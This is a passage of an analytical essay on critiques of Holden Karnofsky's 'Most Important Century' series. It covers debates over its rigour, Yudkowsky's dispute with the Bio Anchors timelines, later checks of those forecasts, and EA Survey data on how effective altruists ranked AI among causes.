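The critic also objected to the structure of the argument. In the essay on humanity's future, Karnofsky says that his view and a "conservative" one, on which settling the galaxy takes 100,000 years to begin, are the same "in the scheme of things". The critic could not see how the argument could be about this particular century if it made no difference in which of a thousand centuries the expansion began. Another forum reader interpreted Karnofsky as responding to the many people who reject his view because it would place us at an extraordinary moment in history. The conservative view does too, yet few people reject it for that reason, so perhaps the reason is a bad one. Karnofsky almost certainly meant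 this, since he adds that the conservative view lacks the same urgency for our generation. But the reader conceded that Karnofsky could have been clearer, and that a philosophy journal would have made him spell it out.

### Wildness and rigour

In *Most important century*, his summary page for the series, Karnofsky says that the thesis has "a wacky, sci-fi feel" and that its claims seem too "wild" to take seriously. The critic saw this as a version of the familiar opening "this may sound crazy, but". Listeners who are warned this way may come to treat their disbelief as a prejudice to overcome, when it might be justified. The critic thought that someone who cared more about finding the truth than about persuading people would leave such language out.

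The critic also thought the language made the thesis attractive. Karnofsky describes living in a "different headspace" from people who expect the future to resemble the recent past, and the critic suspected that young, idealistic effective altruists would want to join him there. Believing that one lives at the turning point of history is more exciting than deciding that the thesis is probably too unlikely. Vivid detail about digital people, runaway growth and settled galaxies can also make the century sound more important, although each additional event the story requires makes the whole story less probable.

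Karnofsky can answer part of this criticism. He knew readers would find his claim absurd, so he had good reason to say so, and he later wrote an essay about that reaction. In it he considered what might justify the skepticism and put numbers on several versions of it. One version was that AI enthusiasts have always promised too much. He cited a review of past forecasts, which found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s seems to have been mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. He concluded that there had been one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, which is not enough to dismiss every later forecast.

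His more general reply is less convincing. Some people presumably will live in the most important century, and Karnofsky argued that we should distrust any reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they do not. He is right, but reasoning that would convince people in many different centuries that theirs is the most important also deserves distrust, and history has more examples of that mistake. A reader of the same essay mentioned the long line of religious groups who expected an unseen force to sweep their society away. Karnofsky accepted that most people who claim such enormous stakes for their cause have to be wrong. He said the question was whether this claim had better arguments or more trustworthy people behind it, and that anyone who had read that far into the series was in a good position to judge.

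The dispute over rigour began when the critic misread Karnofsky and mocked the idea that he had examined his thesis "with as much rigor as possible". A reader pointed out that Karnofsky used those words for a habit of mind he had developed at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and never said that the blog posts met that standard. Someone else who had repeated the accusation corrected himself. The critic still argued that Karnofsky let readers believe he had tested the thesis rigorously for years, while they excused any gaps because these were only blog posts. Another reader agreed that informality was a poor excuse, since Karnofsky's site described the series as the core of his writing on AI. The technical reports supply much of the missing rigour, but none of them covers galactic settlement or lock-in, so the complaint is strongest on those topics.

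### An introductory meeting in Oxford

The critic's evidence about readers was mostly his own experience. He had joined the Research Scholars Programme a little more than two years earlier, and his group discussed drafts of several of the essays, with permission, at one of its first meetings. He remembered feeling incredulous that clever people with traditional degrees, who now belonged to Oxford's philosophy department, seemed to accept an extraordinary view of the world based on fairly loose arguments. He wrote that he had seen the same thing many times since. Later he saw people recommend the series as a standard introduction to AI safety, which he would have been embarrassed to do in front of academics.

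This is one person's memory of a discussion, written down two years later to support a complaint. He doesn't say how many people were there or what they believed before they read the drafts, and people in a seminar often explore an idea without accepting it. But these readers had the drafts before Karnofsky published any of the series, and they had already chosen to join an institute that studied the long-term future. If they found the worldview easy to accept, the series' public success cannot be the reason. The incident is better evidence that these readers were already receptive to the argument than that the essays changed their views.

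The critic distinguished deference, which means adopting a belief because a trusted person holds it, from what he called susceptibility, a taste for big, exciting and unlikely claims. He thought that Karnofsky's expertise and record could not fully explain why people accepted the essays' claims, and that susceptibility explained the rest. Members of the movement liked to think of themselves as people who discover urgent truths that other clever people miss, so a claim's improbability was part of its appeal.

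Deference and attraction to exciting claims would call for different remedies. Readers who defer can be led to a better view if the people they trust change their minds, or if more reliable experts come along. Readers drawn to exciting claims might ignore even a correction from Karnofsky and take up someone else's dramatic idea. The critic's recollections do not distinguish these readers, since both kinds would have agreed at the same meeting. His account of susceptibility is a guess about motives, and he phrased some of it as questions.

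Karnofsky admitted that he and his colleagues had deferred to others before he published the series. He recalled that when they first looked for flaws in the hypothesis, they had picked up their ideas mostly or entirely from other people, and on many factual points they relied on their impression of what people who had thought about the subject believed. Open Philanthropy could pay researchers to check its borrowed beliefs, but few readers could do anything similar.

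### Where the sceptics leave

A community can become too confident in a long argument even if nobody in it defers to anyone or enjoys dramatic claims. The forum critic relied on the economist Philip Trammell's explanation of how this happens. When people hear the first argument for an unusual claim, those who find it unconvincing leave, and the rest stay for the next one. How convincing an argument seems to someone depends partly on its quality and partly on chance, so those who stay to the end include many people to whom the early arguments happened to seem better than they were.

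Suppose an argument has five steps and that 80% of the people who reach each step accept it. Of 100 readers, this is what happens:

| Step | Readers who reach it | Readers who leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 13 |
| 4 | 51 | 10 |
| 5 | 41 | 8 |

About 33 readers are left at the end, so two-thirds have rejected the argument. To the 33, however, it looks widely accepted, because four-fifths of the 41 people who heard the whole case believe it. The sceptics also disagree with one another, and no single objection persuaded more than a fifth of those who considered it. A believer who answers the objections one at a time will therefore find that most people who heard the relevant step agree with the answer. Believers can conclude in good faith that the sceptics have either not listened or made an elementary mistake.

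The sceptical viewer of the animated version fits the pattern. The viewer had put off reading the series because it seemed likely to be unconvincing, then watched the video and was unconvinced. The viewer questioned how people and governments would react, why anyone should expect current methods to produce general AI, how limited physical resources might slow progress, and what practical conclusion followed. Trammell advises counting such people's doubts as evidence, even if a defender of the series could respond to each objection. He would also count people who never started the series, because they may have been right about an argument they did not hear to the end.

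It is hard to say how much the readers who left should count. A sound argument with five difficult steps would also lose readers at each step, and some people leave because they are bored or busy. It also matters what the remaining readers believe. Karnofsky thought the title claim was more likely false than true, so he could accept that most readers would reject it and still think it deserved much more attention. Trammell's reasoning is a better objection to being confident in the claim than to being concerned about it. It also undermines Karnofsky's suggestion that people deep into the series were well placed to judge the argument. Those people had read the most, but readers who found the argument unconvincing were more likely to have left by then.

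The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in 2023 that selection effects can also skew which arguments people find and spread. If a hundred people spend years looking for reasons to fear AI and five look for reasons not to, the case for fear will be longer and more polished, whatever the truth is. A newcomer who compares the two cases fairly will still be misled unless they allow for how much work went into each. Open Philanthropy's willingness to publish the semi-informative priors report is some protection against this, but the organization also funded most of the research Karnofsky relied on.

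The forum critic added that vagueness makes an argument harder to criticize. Criticizing an unclear piece well takes a lot of effort, and people who think poorly of it have little reason to bother. Its supporters may then take the lack of criticism as a sign that it has survived scrutiny. A commenter on the critic's essay was surprised that a text on its way to becoming standard introductory reading had received so little rigorous examination. The commenter overlooked the readers who had questioned Karnofsky closely about growth rates and later revolutions under his own posts. Most newcomers, however, would have found the series through a recommendation and not seen those comments.

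### Outside reviewers and missing experts

Karnofsky anticipated much of this criticism in his 2021 essay on expert opinion. He described a sceptic who thinks the whole thesis feels like "a story smart people are telling themselves" about their place in history, with charts and numbers to rationalise it. Karnofsky said he had sometimes felt this way himself. He disagreed only with the sceptic's plan to ignore the thesis until hundreds or thousands of experts had agreed on it.

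Karnofsky could also point to outside reviewers. Open Philanthropy published reviews of Bio Anchors by machine learning researchers, of the explosive growth report by economists, and of the semi-informative priors report by academics who work on probability and uncertainty. Neuroscientists reviewed the earlier report on the brain, for which Open Philanthropy also published notes from more than 20 conversations with experts. Nobody outside had reviewed the history of AI forecasts or Roodman's long-run growth projection, although much of Roodman's analysis reappears in the explosive growth report. Some reviewers disagreed with the reports in important ways, but according to Karnofsky, none showed that a report contradicted a clear consensus.

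Commissioned reviews are a good remedy for the problem Trammell described, because Open Philanthropy could ask specialists to read a report instead of relying on people who had already found the early steps convincing. But the specialists reviewed the parts separately. An economist could approve the growth models without having a view on whether AI would arrive in time to matter, and a machine learning researcher could accept Cotra's method without accepting any claims about settling the galaxy. The conclusion depends on all the steps being right together, and these reviews did not cover the whole argument. It also means little that a report contradicted no expert consensus, because the question has no experts who could form one.

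Karnofsky doubted that any single field could supply the right experts. He thought forecasting transformative AI had more in common with predicting an election or trading in financial markets than with academic political science or economics. He also warned against relying only on AI researchers, which he compared to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. His caution is sensible, but it leaves readers who cannot check the argument in an awkward position, because apart from the reviewers, the people who had studied the question most closely were mainly those who had made the argument or worked for the organisation acting on it.

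Karnofsky hoped that publication would bring better critics forward. He cited Cunningham's Law, an internet joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. If the hypothesis became "better-known, more widely accepted, and more influential", he wrote, it would get more critical scrutiny. Fame probably does attract critics from outside. But among people who already share an employer, a funder or a group of friends, wider acceptance is more likely to reduce scrutiny, because people who accept the hypothesis have less reason to look for flaws in it. The 2023 critique is evidence for both effects. Its author cared about the series partly because Karnofsky was prominent, and wrote the critique because so few of the people around him seemed to be objecting.

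Karnofsky meant his case for acting without a consensus for people who had looked into the thesis as far as was practical for them, and whose only remaining doubts were that experts had not endorsed it and that it might be self-delusion. He told readers not to promote the hypothesis if it didn't seem correct to them. If the critic was right about the people he met in Oxford, they had reached Karnofsky's conclusion without looking into it that thoroughly.

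## The opposite criticism: the consensus expected AI too late

The forum critic thought effective altruists had accepted too readily that transformative AI might arrive this century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two early writers whose influence Karnofsky acknowledged, thought they expected it too late. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. His criticism of Bio Anchors also applies to the essays, because Karnofsky kept his dates close to Cotra's.

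### Yudkowsky's case against Bio Anchors

Yudkowsky (2021) stages a series of imaginary arguments with forecasters in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the first set in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, extrapolated the growth of computing power, and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. Supercomputers reached his figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

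Yudkowsky argued that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Moravec could plot available computing power on a graph, but he had no measure of the other two, so Yudkowsky considered his forecast worthless even though he got the hardware right. He compared it to reasoning that because the brain runs on about 20 watts, AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. That sounds silly because we know brains and chips use energy very differently, and he thought they would use computation just as differently.

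Cotra had estimated the computing power needed to train a brain-sized model, while Moravec had considered only what was needed to run one. Yudkowsky thought she had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. He thought using several anchors with wide ranges did not help, because averaging irrelevant numbers gives another irrelevant number. He was also suspicious that her median fell 30 years after she wrote, which matched Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away.

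Cotra did allow for new knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that if this were so, programmers using 2006 techniques could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with only 8 to 16 times the computing power. He thought researchers make progress by switching to methods that use computing power differently, which can't be modeled as a steady rate of improvement.

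Late in the dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy asks Yudkowsky how he can call the estimate meaningless and also say that it is too late. Yudkowsky concedes the point and separates his claim that the anchors reveal very little about when AI will arrive from his view, based on his own model of the world, that Cotra's dates are too late. Refuting Bio Anchors removes a reason to expect AI around 2050 without providing one to expect it around 2030. His main argument for an earlier date is that researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation and seldom lose knowledge, so an estimate of the computation required based on current methods will probably be too high.

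The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) pointed out in his review *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky's main example, Moravec, had erred by expecting AI too soon, whereas Yudkowsky was predicting that Cotra would err by expecting it too late. Yudkowsky also published no calculation that a reader could check. The closest he came to giving a number was an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030, which Alexander did not take entirely seriously. Yudkowsky advised adopting plans that would work with two years' warning or less.

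### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied on LessWrong that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra did not make. She had estimated when one very expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. If somebody finds a cheaper route, AI will arrive sooner, so her date is a loose upper limit. Cotra had said this in the report, but she also saw possible causes of delay, such as a lack of suitable data, and so treated the date as a rough central estimate.

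An upper limit is useful only if the expensive route works. Yudkowsky suspected it would not. He guessed that a model with the design of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even if scaled up to the size of a brain. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably be enough, given decades of further work.

Karnofsky was not much troubled by Platt's law. His own median estimate for transformative AI was about 40 years away, and he knew people who had studied the report and expected it within 15. He also thought Moravec deserved more credit. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020 was much better than the usual view that it was nowhere near. This argument is circular because it judges Moravec by Karnofsky's own forecast, but Karnofsky was right that a forecast can be badly off and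 still beat common opinion.

One reader thought this missed Yudkowsky's main point, which was that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in very different ways, so someone has to show that the computation needed for one is evidence about the computation needed for the other. Karnofsky replied that the difference did not refute a guess that people would need no more computation than evolution used. He acknowledged that the argument depended on some shared intuitions, which he found reasonable.

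Karnofsky said Bio Anchors was a tool for making debates about timelines more concrete. It had lengthened his own timelines by showing him that some biological arguments for early AI were weaker than he had thought, though it might have shortened other people's. In the essays, though, he had used it to persuade sceptics that this could be the most important century. A median of 2050 supports that argument about as well as a median of 2030. He also said the report gave people who expected AI soon for unrelated reasons no reason to change their minds.

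This is a good answer on behalf of sceptics, but the difference between 2030 and 2060 would matter a great deal to an effective altruist who already worried about AI and was choosing a career.

### Did the late dates control the money?

Four years later, Yudkowsky (2025) made a broader accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He claimed that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it had used bad reasoning to reach late dates for AI and low estimates of its danger, that these beliefs controlled funding, and that the organisation promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His examples were Cotra's median and a report in which Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that these reports represented the organisation's view and would govern MIRI's chances of a grant.

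He asked for evidence against this, but set a demanding standard. He wanted examples of people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, and who had controlled substantial funding or had the organisation's publicity behind them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Disagreement among staff wasn't enough. He was also unimpressed that Open Philanthropy had conceded a 10% chance by 2036, and compared this to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down as early as next week.

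The most detailed reply came from a researcher who had worked at an academic centre funded by Open Philanthropy. He agreed that around 2020 the organisation believed, roughly, in a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. But he thought these beliefs made little difference to its grants for technical research, because people nearly always prefer to act on the chance that AI comes early, when their work is more likely to matter. Another commenter sensed that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios than the official figures implied. Karnofsky had made a similar point in 2021, in the discussion of his reply to Yudkowsky, saying that he often acted as though he had 10 to 15 years, partly because he thought he could do the most good if that turned out to be true.

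These recollections come from people who were close to the organisation, some of whom have reason to defend it. Karnofsky's remark is stronger evidence because he made it before ChatGPT, and it counts against the claim that a median forecast of 2050 determined how the money was spent. If Yudkowsky remembers the conversations correctly, the remark still doesn't explain why MIRI in particular was treated as it was.

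Yudkowsky has a better case about how Bio Anchors was promoted. Karnofsky had protested that Open Philanthropy released it as a draft for comment, left it in Google Docs and never publicized it. But the essays took Cotra's dates to a much larger audience. Davidson's later report on how fast AI might improve pointed to shorter timelines, and someone who helped build its model said the basic version existed by December 2021. Open Philanthropy published the report about two months after ChatGPT appeared. The delay looks innocent, since reviews and revisions took a year, and Cotra publicly changed her own median to the earlier date of 2040 during 2022. But anyone who relied on the 2021 essays still had the later dates.

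One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy wanted to take seriously the possibility that AI would arrive early, and insisted on confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Karnofsky later raised the same fear in his advice to communicators. If this caution was common, effective altruists outside a small circle would have heard the organisation's later dates for AI's arrival more often than its working assumptions.

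### What Bio Anchors got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened since, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox that used measurements from Epoch, a group that collects data on AI. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend on computing power and how quickly its price would fall. But she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting them to become about 30% more efficient each year when the measured gain was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she expected the efficiency-adjusted computing power available for training to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold.

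Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve came mainly from one study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because transformative AI seemed a harder target. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster at the frontier of AI, where there is more left to discover. Even the unadjusted rate, about 70% a year, would have been much too slow. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

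The error was hard for outsiders to see. In his 2022 review, Alexander adopted the faster rate of algorithmic progress, but at the same time assumed smaller budgets and a slower fall in prices. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He concluded that the changes made little difference, but some of them were cancelling each other out.

Crox put the measured figures into Davidson's 2023 revision of the model. Davidson had allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which by itself moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The measured figures moved it to 2030. Alexander took this as a success for the method, since correcting one or two inputs was enough to bring it into line with current opinion. He also thought that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared and that bigger models had mostly kept improving as predicted, which counts against Yudkowsky's guess about GPT-3. But he credited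 Yudkowsky with arguing that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better well before 2050.

A reply on LessWrong was less generous to Cotra. Alexander had defended her stranger anchors, such as the computation performed by every animal brain in evolutionary history (nearly all of it in nematode worms), on the grounds that the highest and lowest cancelled out. The LessWrong writer compared this to an economist whose growth forecast looks sensible only because a small chance of the Second Coming balances a small chance of helpful aliens, and argued that such extremes would make anyone doubt the middle of the forecast too. The writer also argued that recent progress owed a lot to AI systems doing more computation while answering a question, a change Cotra did not model. The writer estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation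 to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before.

Alexander knew about that change but did not think it big enough to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky's 2021 criticism did not require one. He wrote that even a modest innovation within deep learning would ruin Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Tripling efficiency every year cuts them much faster than that. Yudkowsky was wrong about what larger models could achieve, but right that Cotra's steady rate would badly understate how much researchers learned.

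In Alexander's account of 2026, the dates under discussion run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, even 2043 feels rather late, and most people who give later dates expect current methods to fail. This is one participant's impression of the debate, and it may leave out forecasters who still give dates around 2050 for other reasons. The earliest dates are also disputed. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post expected the best-known forecasts for 2027 to prove much too early and thought Cotra deserved credit for pushing against them. The *AI 2027* team, whose scenario was one of these forecasts, replied that they had chosen a plausible year, perhaps the single likeliest, and had not predicted it with confidence. Nobody has yet built transformative AI, so only the inputs to the older forecast have been tested against evidence, and Alexander is comparing its 2050 median with newer forecasts when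 he calls it implausible.

### Being right and having good reasons

If transformative AI arrives around 2030, Karnofsky was right that it deserved more attention, and it was more urgent than he said. That would not mean his readers had good reasons to agree with him in 2021. Someone who accepted the date because the report was long and its author trustworthy would have been right about the urgency but wrong about the decade. The forum critic objected to how people came to believe the thesis, and an early arrival would not answer that objection. It also applies to people who took an earlier date from Yudkowsky on trust, with less to check.

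In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2025 post, the researcher who gave the most detailed reply called Bio Anchors the worst way of predicting timelines except for all the others. He admitted that it was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense", because Cotra assumed that human designs lag behind nature's by a similar margin in very different fields, and her main support for this was a single eight-page document. Another commenter asked whether anyone should change their mind much over a crazy argument when people could produce an equally crazy one for any other year. The researcher answered that someone who starts with almost no idea can learn a lot from a rough argument if it has some connection to reality.

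A rough calculation can be enough to persuade someone that transformative AI may not be far off, which is what Karnofsky wanted it to do. But choosing between 2030 and 2060 takes much more precision than Cotra's model had. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalled going through her spreadsheet, replacing each input with the value he thought correct, and getting a median of about 2030. (*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's own alternative settings gave medians from 2040 to 2090.) Yudkowsky asked why people did not admit that their intuitions came first, if the same method could produce such different dates. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

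People who ignored such models did not necessarily do better. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Cotra had projected a $1 billion run in 2025. Compared with ordinary expert judgement, Open Philanthropy was early and largely correct about the growth of AI, but it was too confident in later arrival dates. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as soon as the median forecaster now expects.

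### What a 2030 median would have changed

A funder who expected transformative AI by 2030 might have chosen much the same technical research in 2021, because Karnofsky's working assumption of 10 to 15 years already pointed to the early 2030s. One view in *Broad Timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that work designed for an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes later, while work designed for a late arrival transfers less well. If so, acting on early dates would be fairly safe even for someone who thought them unlikely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that some of the work that pays off only if AI comes late has to start now, so a funder who puts it off loses something.

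Yudkowsky thought the late dates did harm by changing what applicants proposed. He argued that if a funder says AI is probably decades away and probably won't kill everyone, it will get academic papers that do more harm than good. A commenter who knew the staff called this a poor description of their attitudes. The researcher from the academic centre said Open Philanthropy had tried to prevent the problem. One of its staff had refused to tell him what they believed in case grantees adapted to it, which he found frustrating at the time.

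The difference would probably have been greatest outside technical research. A student who began a doctorate in 2021 would have finished only a few years before 2030, and a career in government might not have advanced far enough by then to matter. Karnofsky's advice to put oneself in a position to help later makes more sense with a median of 2060. With the earlier date, a funder had more reason to recruit experienced people immediately and to pay for public warnings and policy work, but it might have had trouble finding anyone to pay. The same researcher could not remember many such projects being ready for funding in 2020, and Karnofsky was already short of people to support.

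A reader of another forum post, *Enough about AI timelines*, complained that people plan too much around a median year when they should plan around the whole range of dates. Karnofsky seems to have avoided this mistake in his own work. His essays did give a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but readers were likely to remember 2060, and he mentioned only in a LessWrong comment that he tended to act as though he had 10 to 15 years.

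## Did effective altruists' cause rankings change?

Both groups of critics assumed that effective altruists had come to share a view about AI, and that Karnofsky and his colleagues had helped to shape it. If the essays had a large effect on this view, effective altruists should have ranked AI higher relative to other causes after the summer of 2021. They did, but AI's rating had already been rising for years.

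### Who answers and what they rate

The longest record of these rankings is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. Respondents rate how much priority effective altruists should give each of a list of causes. The ratings are 1 (should get no resources), 2 (not a priority, but should get some resources), 3 (should get significant resources, but less than the top priorities), 4 (a near-top priority) and 5 (the top priority).

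Respondents rate each cause separately, so AI's rating can rise without any other cause's rating falling. In 2019, about one in six respondents who named any top priority named more than one, according to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*. The ranking of causes comes from comparing their average ratings, and perhaps few respondents hold exactly that ranking themselves.

Anyone can take the survey. In *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, Todd (2020), who worked at 80,000 Hours, questioned whether the movement should set its priorities by an open poll. Todd estimated that only about 40% of highly engaged effective altruists had taken the survey the year before. Rethink Priorities has said that the movement's size and the share of members the survey reaches are uncertain.

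The survey also reaches different people each time. The median respondent had been in the movement for one year in 2018 and three years in 2019, according to the demographic report in the *EA Survey 2019 Series*. The same group of people would have gained only one year, so some of any change between surveys comes from differences in who answered.

### From third place to joint first

In 2019, AI risk had the third-highest average rating, behind global poverty and cause prioritisation (research into which problems matter most). It also ranked third on a cruder measure, the number of people calling it the top priority, behind global poverty and climate change, which had overtaken AI risk since 2018. In the 2020 survey, AI risk and cause prioritisation were almost level in second place, with global poverty still clearly ahead, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. Rethink Priorities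 published these results on 29 July 2021, about two weeks after the first essay, but respondents had answered before the essays appeared.

In the next survey, in November and December 2022, about 3,000 people rated the causes. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, found global poverty and AI risk at the top, with biosecurity (preventing pandemics and biological attacks) close behind. For any two of these three causes, the same person rated one above the other close to 50% of the time, counting ties as half. In 2024, when about 1,850 people answered, AI and global health shared first place, each with an average rating just under 4. About 35% of respondents called AI a top priority, and about 30% called global health one.

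The share of people who rated a cause 4 or 5 gives a better idea of how far opinion moved. The 2019 figures come from Rethink Charity, which gave a range for most causes. Most of the 2024 figures come from *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's summary for Rethink Priorities.

| Cause | Near-top or top priority, 2019 | Near-top or top priority, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
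| Global poverty and health | 62% | about 70% |
| AI risk | 44–49% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 44–49% | 62% |
| Climate change | 44–49% | about 35% |
| Mental health | 22–29% | 19% |

The share of people who placed AI near the top rose by more than 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, the largest gain of any cause in the table, while climate change fell the most. AI caught up with global poverty even though more people also placed global poverty near the top in 2024 than in 2019. Global poverty's average rating, however, has fallen since 2015.

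These figures only partly support the forum critic's complaint. Effective altruists came to take AI much more seriously, but 30% still rated it 3 or lower in 2024. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. More people chose a mild yes or a mild no than the neutral option, which suggests two camps. A high rating for AI is also weak evidence that someone accepts Karnofsky's thesis, since a person who gives transformative AI a 10% chance this century could reasonably call it a top priority.

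### The most engaged members had already moved

In 2019, Rethink Charity asked people whether they had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% had. Of those who had changed, most had started with global poverty, and just over half now chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad area. AI was the most common new top priority among people who had started with global poverty or animal welfare, although the rest had moved to many different causes. Among people who picked the long-term future, 55% had come to it from another cause. These changes happened at least a year and a half before Karnofsky began publishing the "Most Important Century" essays on Cold Takes.

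Todd used the same survey to compare ordinary members with the movement's leaders. Gertler (2019), in *EA Leaders Forum*, had reported how executives, researchers and other experienced staff at effective altruist organisations would divide the movement's resources. About 30 of them answered, in the summer of 2019. Todd set their answers beside the top causes of the roughly 450 survey respondents who gave themselves the highest score for engagement:

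| | Longtermist causes | Building the movement and choosing causes | Near-term causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' ideal division of resources | 54% | 20% | 24% |
| Top cause of the most engaged respondents | 48% | 28% | 24% |

The two questions differ, since a person can think AI is the best cause and still want to spend most of the money elsewhere, but the match is close. Todd found a similar match among members of the Effective Altruism Forum. Among people who described themselves as moderately engaged, however, the most popular causes were global poverty and climate change.

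The essays could have had only a limited effect on the rankings because they appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where readers already favoured longtermist causes. In 2019, members of LessWrong had about 2.5 times the odds of other survey respondents of making AI a top priority, after Rethink Charity adjusted for other differences. The essays could still have moved forum readers from, say, biosecurity to AI, or made them more confident. But moderately engaged people, who had the most room to change their rankings, were less likely to come across the series.

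### When the other causes peaked

Rethink Priorities ran no survey in 2021, so the essays appeared between the 2020 and 2022 surveys. Elsey and Moss describe AI's rise from 2019 to 2022 as steady. They found sharper jumps for biosecurity and nuclear security between 2020 and 2022, and suggested that the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine might have caused them.

In the analysis of the 2024 survey, Ballan says that ratings of most causes rose until about 2020 and that several, including nuclear security, then fell. This contradicts the account above, in which nuclear security's rating jumped in the two years after 2020.

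For nuclear security and biosecurity, the earlier account is more believable. Moss, who worked on both analyses, confirmed in a comment that ratings of the two causes rose between 2019 and 2022 among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents. The write-up of the 2024 results also lists the war in Ukraine among the likely reasons for the 2020 peak, but Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. It also cites a loss of funds connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. These events might explain a peak in 2022 followed by a decline, but not a peak in 2020.

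The later account may well be right about climate change and mental health. According to Elsey and Moss, respondents rated both about as highly in 2022 as in 2018. If ratings rose between 2018 and 2020, as the 2024 analysis reports, they must have fallen again by 2022.

The disagreement does not affect AI, which rose throughout in both accounts.

### Changed minds or changed members

AI's average rating can rise even if nobody changes their mind, because the mix of respondents can change. Highly engaged people rate AI higher than less engaged people do, and their share of the sample grew from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. If 65% of highly engaged people and 30% of the others placed AI at or near the top in every survey, the share of the whole sample doing so would be 45% with the 2019 mix and 49% with the 2022 mix.

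So this change in the sample's makeup adds about four points, and a 20-point gain would require nearly everyone in the sample to be highly engaged. Moss also reported that AI's rating rose within both groups between 2019 and 2022, which a change in the groups' relative sizes cannot explain.

The gap between the groups was still large in 2022. Elsey and Moss looked at which causes got each person's highest rating:

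| | Only longtermist causes rated highest | Only near-term causes rated highest |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged | 47% | 13% |
| Less engaged | 26% | 31% |

Many of the remaining respondents gave their highest rating to causes of both kinds. Among highly engaged respondents, AI had the highest average rating of any cause, and biosecurity also rated above global poverty. Less engaged respondents rated climate change above most causes other than global poverty.

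The survey's definition of engagement may exaggerate this difference. The highest level describes someone who perhaps helps run a group or works at an organisation aligned with effective altruism. One commenter pointed out that someone with a career in global health outside the movement would therefore count as less engaged, however committed they were. Moss accepted that engagement and commitment differ, but replied that people who had pledged to give part of their income to charity also leaned towards longtermist causes, which he found surprising.

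People who dislike a movement's priorities may also leave and stop answering its surveys, much as the sceptics in Trammell's account stop reading an argument that fails to persuade them. In the discussion under Todd's post, Denise Melchin suspected that people who weren't compelled by longtermism had stopped calling themselves effective altruists while giving as much to charity as before. The philosopher Michael Plant thought such departures explained more of the movement's agreement than persuasion did. Jonas Vollmer knew more people who had converted than people who had left, but Melchin wondered how many of those converts would agree with his description. She had remained fairly agnostic about longtermism but had put the community's preferences before her own, so she might have looked like a convert from the outside, and someone like her could answer the survey either way.

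In the 2019 figures, many members said they had switched causes. But the figures cover only people who were still involved enough to answer. Among respondents whose interest in the movement had fallen over the previous year, a difference over causes was the second most common reason given.

New arrivals can also change the average. In the winter of 2023–24, almost a third of those asked thought they would probably not have got involved unless the movement had been working on the causes that interested them at the time. A movement known for AI will therefore attract some people who already care about AI and miss others who would have come for global health. The essays may have contributed by giving newcomers a reason to join, which would raise the average even if no existing member changed their ranking.

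Replying to a reader who thought the rankings followed funding, Moss guessed that much of what drew existing members to longtermist causes was probably the support of prominent effective altruists, partly independently of what they funded. Karnofsky's essays are an example of such support, but so are several other people's books and talks, many of which came earlier.

### Dividing the resources

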